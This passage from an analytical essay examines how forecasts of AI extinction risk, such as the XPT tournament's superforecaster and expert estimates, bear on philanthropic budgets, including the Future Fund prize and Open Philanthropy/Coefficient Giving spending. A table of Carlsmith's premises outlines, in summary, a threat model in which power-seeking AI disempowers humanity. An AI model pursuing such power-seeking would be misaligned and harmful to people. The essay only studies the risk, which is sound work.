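Pathogens are harder to compare with AI. FRI kept questions about catastrophic pandemics out of the main tournament because it feared that discussion might generate dangerous information. It asked them in separate surveys instead, with no debate or written rationales. For engineered and natural pathogens combined, superforecasters gave a 0.012% chance of extinction and biorisk experts gave 1.01%. The estimated extinction risk from AI is therefore about 32 times the risk from pathogens for superforecasters, but only 3 times for experts. A funder choosing between AI and pandemic prevention does have to decide which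 group to trust, and the experts' 1.01% comes from just seven people.

For catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' order changes to nuclear war at 4%, AI at 2.13% and pathogens at 1.8%. Experts still put AI first, at 12% against 8% for nuclear war.

Turning these probabilities into budget shares requires an assumption about diminishing returns. Suppose the next dollar removes a fraction k/S of a risk, where S is what everyone already spends on that risk and k measures how easy it is to reduce. Total spending is ideally divided so that the next dollar does the same good whichever risk it goes to, which happens when spending on each risk is proportional to probability × loss × k. If loss and k are the same for all three risks, the ideal shares of total spending, rounded, are as follows.

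| Probabilities used | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 82% | 16% | 3% |
| Extinction, experts | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 27% | 50% | 23% |

AI's share of the budget depends more on whether the funder wants to prevent extinction or catastrophe than on whether it uses superforecasters' or experts' estimates. A funder who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible can combine the two outcomes. Subtracting the superforecasters' extinction figures from their catastrophe figures leaves roughly a 1.75% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity without ending it, and 3.93% for nuclear war. If such disasters kill 10% of people on average, expected deaths are about 44 million from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. If they kill 20%, expected deaths are about 58 million from AI and 69 million from nuclear war. The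 two risks are equal at about 14%, and nobody knows the average death toll well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

### How the participants would have spent the money

FRI also asked XPT participants to divide resources themselves, before and after the tournament. They allocated an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on every question, except that in the final survey superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second.

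The $50 billion question is about total spending, like the table above, while the other two are about what to add to existing efforts. Superforecasters could rank nuclear war first for total spending and AI first for extra money without contradicting themselves if they thought AI was underfunded, which is the explanation Hadshar suggests. Their answers are therefore some evidence about the third term in the formula, which the tournament did not cover.

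These answers are fairly weak evidence because nobody could score them, and a judgment from 2022 about where extra money would help most goes out of date as new money arrives. The formula would give the whole $10,000 to a single cause, since so small a sum would hardly exhaust the best opportunity. Participants who split it were probably hedging or following some other rule. The survey also covered only catastrophic risks, so a funder can't use it to decide whether AI deserves money that would otherwise go to malaria.

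### AI against global health

The choice between funding AI risk reduction and malaria prevention depends on the absolute probability of extinction from AI, because the cost of preventing a malaria death doesn't change with AI forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk of extinction from AI, and count only the 8 billion people alive today. If the risk is 0.38%, the money saves 30,400 lives in expectation (0.0038 × 0.001 × 8 billion), or about $33,000 per life. If the risk is 3%, it saves 240,000, or about $4,200 per life.

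GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the charity evaluator's list of recommended programs, gives average costs per life saved for money it directed in 2022–2024, ranging from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. On these assumptions, AI safety is about as cost-effective as GiveWell's programs under the experts' estimate, and six to nine times less cost-effective under the superforecasters'.

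Average cost-effectiveness overstates a little how much good additional funding for global health would do, because the next dollar does less good than the average one. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that it estimated to be at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and its average was 16 times. The least cost-effective grant it approved may therefore have done about half as much good per dollar as the average.

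The assumption that a billion dollars removes 0.1% of AI risk is a much bigger problem. Many good studies support GiveWell's figures, but GiveWell (2017) still treats cost-effectiveness as one consideration alongside the strength of the evidence and an organization's track record. No comparable evidence supports the 0.1%. If the true figure were 1%, the costs would fall to $3,300 and $420 per life, and AI would match or beat global health on either group's estimate. If it were 0.01%, they would rise to $330,000 and $42,000, and AI would be less cost-effective than global health on both. A tenfold error in this assumption would change the costs more than the eightfold disagreement between the groups does.

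Timing also matters to a funder who cares only about people alive today. Superforecasters place more than nine-tenths of the extinction risk after 2050, by which time many of those 8 billion people will have died of other causes, whereas experts place over a third of it before 2050.

### Counting future people

David Thorstad's blog post *High Risk, Low Reward*, about his paper of the same name, starts with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Survivors of the first war would probably rebuild civilization. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents every later generation from existing.

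Counting future generations can easily matter more than the difference between the forecasts. With the same 0.1% assumption, AI work beats all of GiveWell's programs even at 0.38% if extinction would mean the loss of more than about 75 billion present and future lives, a little over nine for each person now living. Counting future generations doesn't change how AI compares with nuclear war as a cause of extinction, since both would destroy the same future.

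Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think the risk is high should expect less from reducing it. In the simplest version of the model, r is the chance of extinction in each century and v is the value of a century that humanity survives. If people survive this century, they can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one, with a total value of v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v. The r cancels because a higher risk in every century also shortens the future that people can expect if they survive this one.

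In this model, the XPT's dispute about the level of risk hardly affects the result. AI accounts for only part of the total risk, so the gain is f × v multiplied by AI's share of that risk. Superforecasters put total extinction risk by 2100 at 1%, with AI accounting for about 38% of it, and experts put it at 6%, with AI accounting for about 50%. If each later century is as risky as the period to 2100 and contains 8 billion lives, the cost per life is about $330 on the superforecasters' figures and $250 on the experts'. Both are well below the cost per life of GiveWell's programs, so a funder can accept that the value is not astronomical and still favor AI. But that conclusion still depends on the invented 0.1%.

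In another paper, described in *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that leading models inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. One mistake he identifies is assuming that humanity will grow to the largest population its resources could support.

Thorstad's critics mostly attack the assumption that risk will stay high. The reply *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even if his reasoning makes reducing this century's risk 100 times less valuable, doing so still has a higher expected value than short-term interventions. To avoid that conclusion, one would have to be nearly certain that humanity will never get the risk down to almost nothing. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that the constant risk could be much lower than the 0.1% a year used by the economist Nicholas Stern, which Yew-Kwang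 Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1% a year and 10,000 at 0.01%, so someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years.

### Median or mean

The choice of average matters just as much for the forecasts themselves. Suppose five people put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. Their median is 0.4% and their mean is 4.7%, nearly twelve times higher. The 20% forecast contributes 4 of those 4.7 percentage points.

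A funder who thinks any of the forecasters could be right, but can't tell which, should use the mean. The value of prevention rises in proportion to the probability, so if the risk is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%, preventing it is worth as much as preventing a risk of 1.7%. A funder who trusts the XPT's two groups equally should therefore use 1.7%, which makes the cost in the earlier example about $7,400 per life. Both groups could still be wrong in the same direction, as Karger warns.

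Each group's median also leaves out much of the disagreement within the group. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The experts' mean must be at least about 3.8%, which is what it would be if every expert gave the lowest answer consistent with the median and those quartiles.

The main objection to the mean is that one careless or extreme answer can dominate it. The mean also barely changes whether a forecaster answers one in a million or one in a trillion. In the XPT, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. If forecasters are all trying to measure the same quantity and tend to be off by some factor, the geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the five forecasts multiplied together) makes more sense. It gives 0.47% in the example, close to the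 median. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some superforecasters answered zero.

Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertain conditional probabilities span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. These figures fairly describe the world we probably live in, but a funder paying for prevention gets much of the expected benefit from the less likely case in which the risk is high, and a median can leave that case out entirely.

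### Critics who prefer the low estimates

Some readers of the XPT took it as proof that effective altruists exaggerate AI risk. They argued that superforecasters had done better than specialists in Tetlock's earlier research, so people who quote 10% or more should lower their estimates. Superforecasters have continued to give low figures. In a 2025 METR study, their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.15%, although the researchers had asked for intuitive impressions rather than worked-out forecasts. Thorstad, who is far more skeptical, put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002% in 2021. If that were the extinction risk, the billion dollars in the earlier example would save fewer than two present lives.

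These critics can also use the XPT to argue about priorities. In *The Precipice*, Ord put existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, a ratio of 100 to 1. The superforecasters' ratio for extinction is 5 to 1. Ord also rated engineered pandemics a far greater risk than nuclear war, while the superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear war 7.4 times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. The comparison isn't exact, because Ord's estimates cover more than extinction, but a funder who based priorities on his book would have some reason to move money toward nuclear risk.

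Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one reason to distrust rankings like Ord's. People who study existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyze. Someone who first hears of such a risk can reasonably give it something like a 10% chance, but should expect better evidence to lower that figure more often than raise it. AI may rank high partly because the analysis of its risks is still at that early stage.

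The usual reply to the superforecasters' low estimates is that they were no more accurate than experts on the XPT's resolved questions, and that other skilled forecasters give much higher estimates. A funder can also accept the low estimates and still rank AI above the other extinction risks, as the superforecasters did. The low estimates weaken the case for moving money from global health to AI risk much more than they weaken the case for spending on AI risk from a budget already set aside for preventing extinction.

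### Critics who reject all the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no estimate of existential risk from AI is reliable enough to guide public policy. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, and astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts from which they can extrapolate to large ones. AI has no comparable set of past events and no tested theory, so forecasters can only guess. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal makes a similar comparison with terrorism. Deaths from terrorist attacks are common enough to reveal a trend, but deaths from AI are too few, and a trend drawn from today's systems would be of little use in predicting the effects of future ones.

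Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show who is right about very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. The second could overestimate extinction risk by a factor of 10,000, yet their scores would be almost impossible to tell apart. With a floor of ε, their average scores differ by about ε² under a logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score. Detecting a difference of d takes on the order of 1/d² forecasts, so detecting a 1% floor would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

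They suspect that self-selection has inflated the published estimates, and if they had to rely on either group, they would choose the superforecasters. They also worry that policymakers might multiply a guess by billions of lives, which would make even a 1% chance of catastrophe seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor talk of policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret very differently. Hickman, who worked at FRI before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks that numbers help people see where they disagree and track how opinion changes. She gives the example of Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on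 February 11, 2022, about two weeks before the invasion.

The Ukraine example doesn't answer the objection, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. Another of Hickman's examples unintentionally supports them by showing how easily even a professional can lose track of very small probabilities. She imagines a skeptic who puts AI risk at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a major AI-enabled cyberattack, which the skeptic gives a 1% chance. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's estimate.

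Hickman is more persuasive about allocation. Someone has to divide money among asteroids, climate change and AI, and she argues that a solid case for a very unlikely disaster is less useful for that decision than many speculative cases for a larger one. Any division of the money implies some view of the AI risk, even if nobody estimates it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if the risk is so uncertain, the two can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it, and they should want policies that also work well if the risk is high.

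Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to governments and say that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". They argue that a state needs reasons its citizens could accept before it restricts their freedom. A foundation that pays for safety research with its own money restricts nobody's freedom, so this part of the argument largely doesn't apply to it. It does apply when a foundation funds a campaign for legal limits on AI, because the campaigners must justify those limits to people who reject the forecast. The argument about reliability applies to both kinds of grant.

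## How funders have used forecasts in deciding what to spend on AI

Since 2022, two large funders have publicly asked how their AI spending should depend on the probability of catastrophe. The FTX Future Fund tied prize money to particular probabilities shortly before it collapsed. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has funded a lot of forecasting, but its published reasons for spending more on AI have little to do with tournament estimates of extinction risk.

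### The Future Fund's Worldview Prize

The Future Fund gave away money made at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and AI was one of its top priorities. In September 2022 it offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published his own probability for each of three claims, along with the values to which an entrant would have to move it to win a $500,000 prize.

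| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control of it causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Moving either of the first two below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. Beckstead called his figures fair betting odds and did not claim that a tested model supported them. He thought it quite possible that the fund's work on AI was "a misguided sideshow", or that AI deserved even more money. Learning which was true would change how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

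He described his probability of AGI arriving in a given year as about twice as high at the start of the period as in 2100, which works out to roughly a 41% chance by 2070. Multiplying that by 15%, the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by then, gives a fairly high overall risk of about 6%.

The XPT was still running when the prize opened, and it soon produced estimates beyond the fund's thresholds. In its follow-up survey, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. If Beckstead had adopted the experts' figure, he would have passed the threshold for the $500,000 prize, and the superforecasters' figure would have taken him past the one for $1.5 million. The comparison is loose, because his question also covered disasters short of extinction and had no 2100 deadline.

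Superforecasters had a limited role in the prize. Good Judgment Inc., a company that employs them, was to choose a panel to review popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. Beckstead noted that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term events and described them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people". He wanted them as a check on the fund's bias, since entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake.

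Some people working on AI safety thought the fund was rewarding the wrong activity. One argued that a huge prize for a narrow task would draw researchers away from making AI safe, and that a working safety technique would lower the first probability more convincingly than an essay. Another expected that a move from 15% to 7% or 35% would change AI's share of the budget but not end spending on AI, so the fund would still need good projects. A defender replied that the answer was worth a lot to this funder, because a high enough estimate might lead it to spend almost everything on AI. The first critic largely agreed. Even several top prizes would have been a cheap way to correct a serious error, compared with a budget of hundreds of millions.

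In November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. The fund had made the clearest attempt to tie a budget to a probability, but Beckstead had never said how much it would spend on AI if the probability were 7% or 35%.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy did not want entrants' work to go to waste, so it gave advance notice of "a new contest, not a continuation". It offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays on two of Beckstead's questions: the chance of AGI by 2043, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

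In Open Philanthropy's contest, a panel of employees judged how much each essay informed their thinking, giving two-thirds of the weight to changes in their beliefs and one-third to clearer concepts. The contest had no thresholds, and an essay could win by identifying what to research next, even if it changed nobody's estimate. Open Philanthropy wanted considerations its staff had missed, and it made no promise about how a new probability would affect its grants.

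The judges' initial estimates varied widely, from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The tenfold range on catastrophe, among staff of a single funder, is slightly larger than the gap between the XPT's two medians, though individual XPT participants differed far more. A funder has to decide whose estimate a tournament's would replace before it can decide whether to defer to the tournament.

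Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. Most of the winning essays, including Bates's on uncertainty in AI risk, argued for lower risk or later AGI. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft cautioned that the judges had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and he did not report whether any judge had changed an estimate. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any essay received, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

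### Superforecasters review an in-house estimate

Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, had earlier estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied them. Beckstead had found these probabilities reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report, taking over a project that the Future Fund had started.

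Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compared their medians with his own numbers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and understand its situation becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
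| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the problem was more likely to arise than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their probabilities for the first three premises gives 42%, compared with 21% for his. For the last three, their product is 0.5% and his is 25%, about fifty times higher. Like the skeptics in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the superforecasters expected capable AI but doubted that it would defeat humanity.

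Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, compared with the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Medians don't multiply exactly, and some critics think that splitting an argument into many steps pushes the answer too low. In the same project, the superforecasters also estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. They put it at 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, and gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then, which implies a risk of at least 2.4%. A funder could take 0.2%, 1% or 2.4% from one study of one group, although the last figure covers a much longer period.

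Carlsmith said he had moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone on long-term questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He also saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last premise, which he considered largely a matter of ethics. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so the ethical disagreement explains a small part of the difference.

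He gave a good reason for changing his view at least a little: if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower numbers had to make him less so. The size of the change depended on how much the numbers surprised him, and he thought he would have expected lower numbers anyway. He also acknowledged that good forecasters may succeed because of how they weigh considerations, which their written arguments might not show. That weakens his first reason for limiting the change, because a forecaster can be right without writing a persuasive explanation.

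Carlsmith was speaking for himself, as a researcher who did not set the budget. His is still the most detailed public account of how someone inside a large funder weighed superforecasters' estimates of AI risk.

### The forecasting program and its closure

Open Philanthropy had been funding forecasting research for some time. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for FRI, though it did not fund the XPT itself. It added $150,000 for the project that brought skeptics and worried experts together.

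Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official focus area in early 2024, with two full-time staff. Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* that the program mainly aimed to improve high-stakes decisions, both by getting decision-makers to use forecasts and by supplying accurate forecasts on questions that could affect their choices. His team also managed forecasting within the organization, where grantmakers often predicted the outcomes of grants they approved. These predictions resolve in a few years, so staff can score them.

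FRI received its largest award in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) records a grant of $10.08 million over three years for work that included improving methods for forecasting existential risk, estimating such risks and looking for early warning signs. The grant brought Open Philanthropy's total support for FRI to nearly $17 million, including the 2022 money, the prize and several smaller grants.

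Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited applications for AI tools that forecast or reason well, with a budget of $8 million to $10 million. On February 25, 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30, but Coefficient Giving continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI.

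Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice. In the discussion of *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, about a small group that builds forecasting tools, a member recalled that the Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving had both taken an interest in such work, but both programs "closed fairly quickly". The member added that most funders in effective altruism now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk. That may explain the closure, but Coefficient Giving has not confirmed it.

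### The dispute over whether forecasting is worth funding

In April 2026 a forecaster who had been ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year urged effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. He estimated that the movement had spent close to $100 million on it, enough that clear benefits should be visible by now. He knew of no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, whereas funders of animal welfare can point to hens out of cages and funders of malaria nets to lives saved. He thought forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture. He argued that funders who back risky projects in the hope of a few big successes have to stop funding the ones that fail.

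FRI's chief executive, who acknowledged an obvious interest in the matter, replied that he shared many of the concerns and that the impact had fallen far short of his hopes. But he said that FRI had advised AI companies and government agencies on decisions he could not discuss, and that its commissioned research had directly informed Coefficient Giving's grants. Outsiders can't check these claims, so the critic's request for public evidence remains mostly unanswered.

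Public evidence supports one of his examples, that the XPT partly inspired a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. In that call, from November 2023, Open Philanthropy argued that existing tests could not settle the debate over how much AI would soon be able to do. It cited the XPT as an example, since participants had broadly agreed about how fast benchmark scores would rise but still disagreed about the danger. It also cited early evidence from FRI's adversarial collaboration that harder, more realistic tests could change people's minds. The call led to $25 million in grants, including $100,000 to FRI for a benchmark of how well AI models forecast.

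Open Philanthropy probably overstated the agreement, since the experts were more inclined than the superforecasters to expect high scores. Even so, this is the best-documented effect of the XPT on a funder's spending. It came from the participants' disagreements, and the spending would have made as much sense if both groups' estimates of extinction risk had been ten times higher.

Other readers asked which grants forecasting should compete with. One noted that nearly all of the chief executive's examples concerned AI, and said FRI should therefore have to beat other AI safety grants to get funding. The chief executive broadly agreed, but argued that an AI safety portfolio should include some work on measuring AI's progress and risks. Moving forecasting grants into the AI fund should make them compete in roughly this way. The critic welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving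 to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

### What Coefficient Giving spends on AI, and why

Spending on AI safety has grown greatly over the same period. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals.

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
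| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gave two main reasons for the urgency. First, many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and she does too, because of rapid progress, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of the technology. Second, Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to grow now so that they can use the money well. She did not mention the XPT or give any probability of extinction.

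Another public explanation, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), mentions the tournament because of what its participants got wrong. Alexander Berger wrote that AI models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts had predicted, and he cited FRI's accuracy results to show that experts had done better. Berger had spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He now thought that people with short AI timelines had predicted events much better than he had.

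Even then, in March, he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but within six months it was on course to triple. No new tournament estimate of extinction risk could explain such a fast change, and Coefficient Giving itself emphasizes staff time as the limit.

Berger's account of technical safety research also shows that a funder can spend more because each dollar can achieve more, even when its estimate of the risk stays the same. In early 2025 his staff concluded that more capable models had made practical safety experiments easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. Technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

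Coefficient Giving's staff use forecasts when they make the case for AI safety. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published shortly before the organization changed its name from Open Philanthropy, cited a survey of experts and superforecasters. They expected the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic to be five times higher by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests. Within months, AI models had reached some of those abilities. This forecast was more useful to a grantmaker than the XPT's extinction figures because people could check whether the development had happened and start guarding against the danger.

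These public explanations, some written to attract donors, don't include everything that staff considered. Staff may have often discussed tournament estimates in private. FRI's commissioned research suggests that they did discuss forecasts of some kind, and a funder that already believed the risk was high would have little need to repeat the estimate each time it raised the budget.

It is harder to see how Coefficient Giving divides money among causes. Berger wrote that it has traditionally tried to equalize the good done by the last dollar within causes, and sometimes across them. It still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", that is, between different moral and empirical outlooks and between programs. He did not say whether it uses a probability of extinction in those decisions, or which one. Because nearly every fund was growing, he wanted staff to worry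 less about such trade-offs and more about creating organizations worth funding.

Open Philanthropy had also lost some of the people best placed to make the comparison. In 2025 it closed its team for setting priorities among global catastrophic risks. The team's last leader said it had done little of this work despite its name, partly because the staff running each program knew their own fields better than the team did. Carlsmith and several other long-serving AI strategy researchers left the same year, and Berger listed rebuilding a research team as a possible priority for 2026.

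Coefficient Giving's spending totals are compatible with very different views of the risk. In 2025 it spent 5.4 times as much on AI as on biosecurity. The XPT's experts rated extinction from AI about 3 times as likely as extinction from pathogens, and its superforecasters rated it about 32 times as likely. The spending ratio falls between the two, but it is weak evidence of either group's influence, since governments and other donors also spend money on these risks and some work is easier to fund. Biosecurity grants grew slightly faster than AI grants in 2025, so the rise in AI spending did not come from a shift away from pandemics.

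In 2026 EA Funds replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which for now will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. A donor who agrees with the XPT superforecasters that nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe would have to give elsewhere to support most nuclear work.
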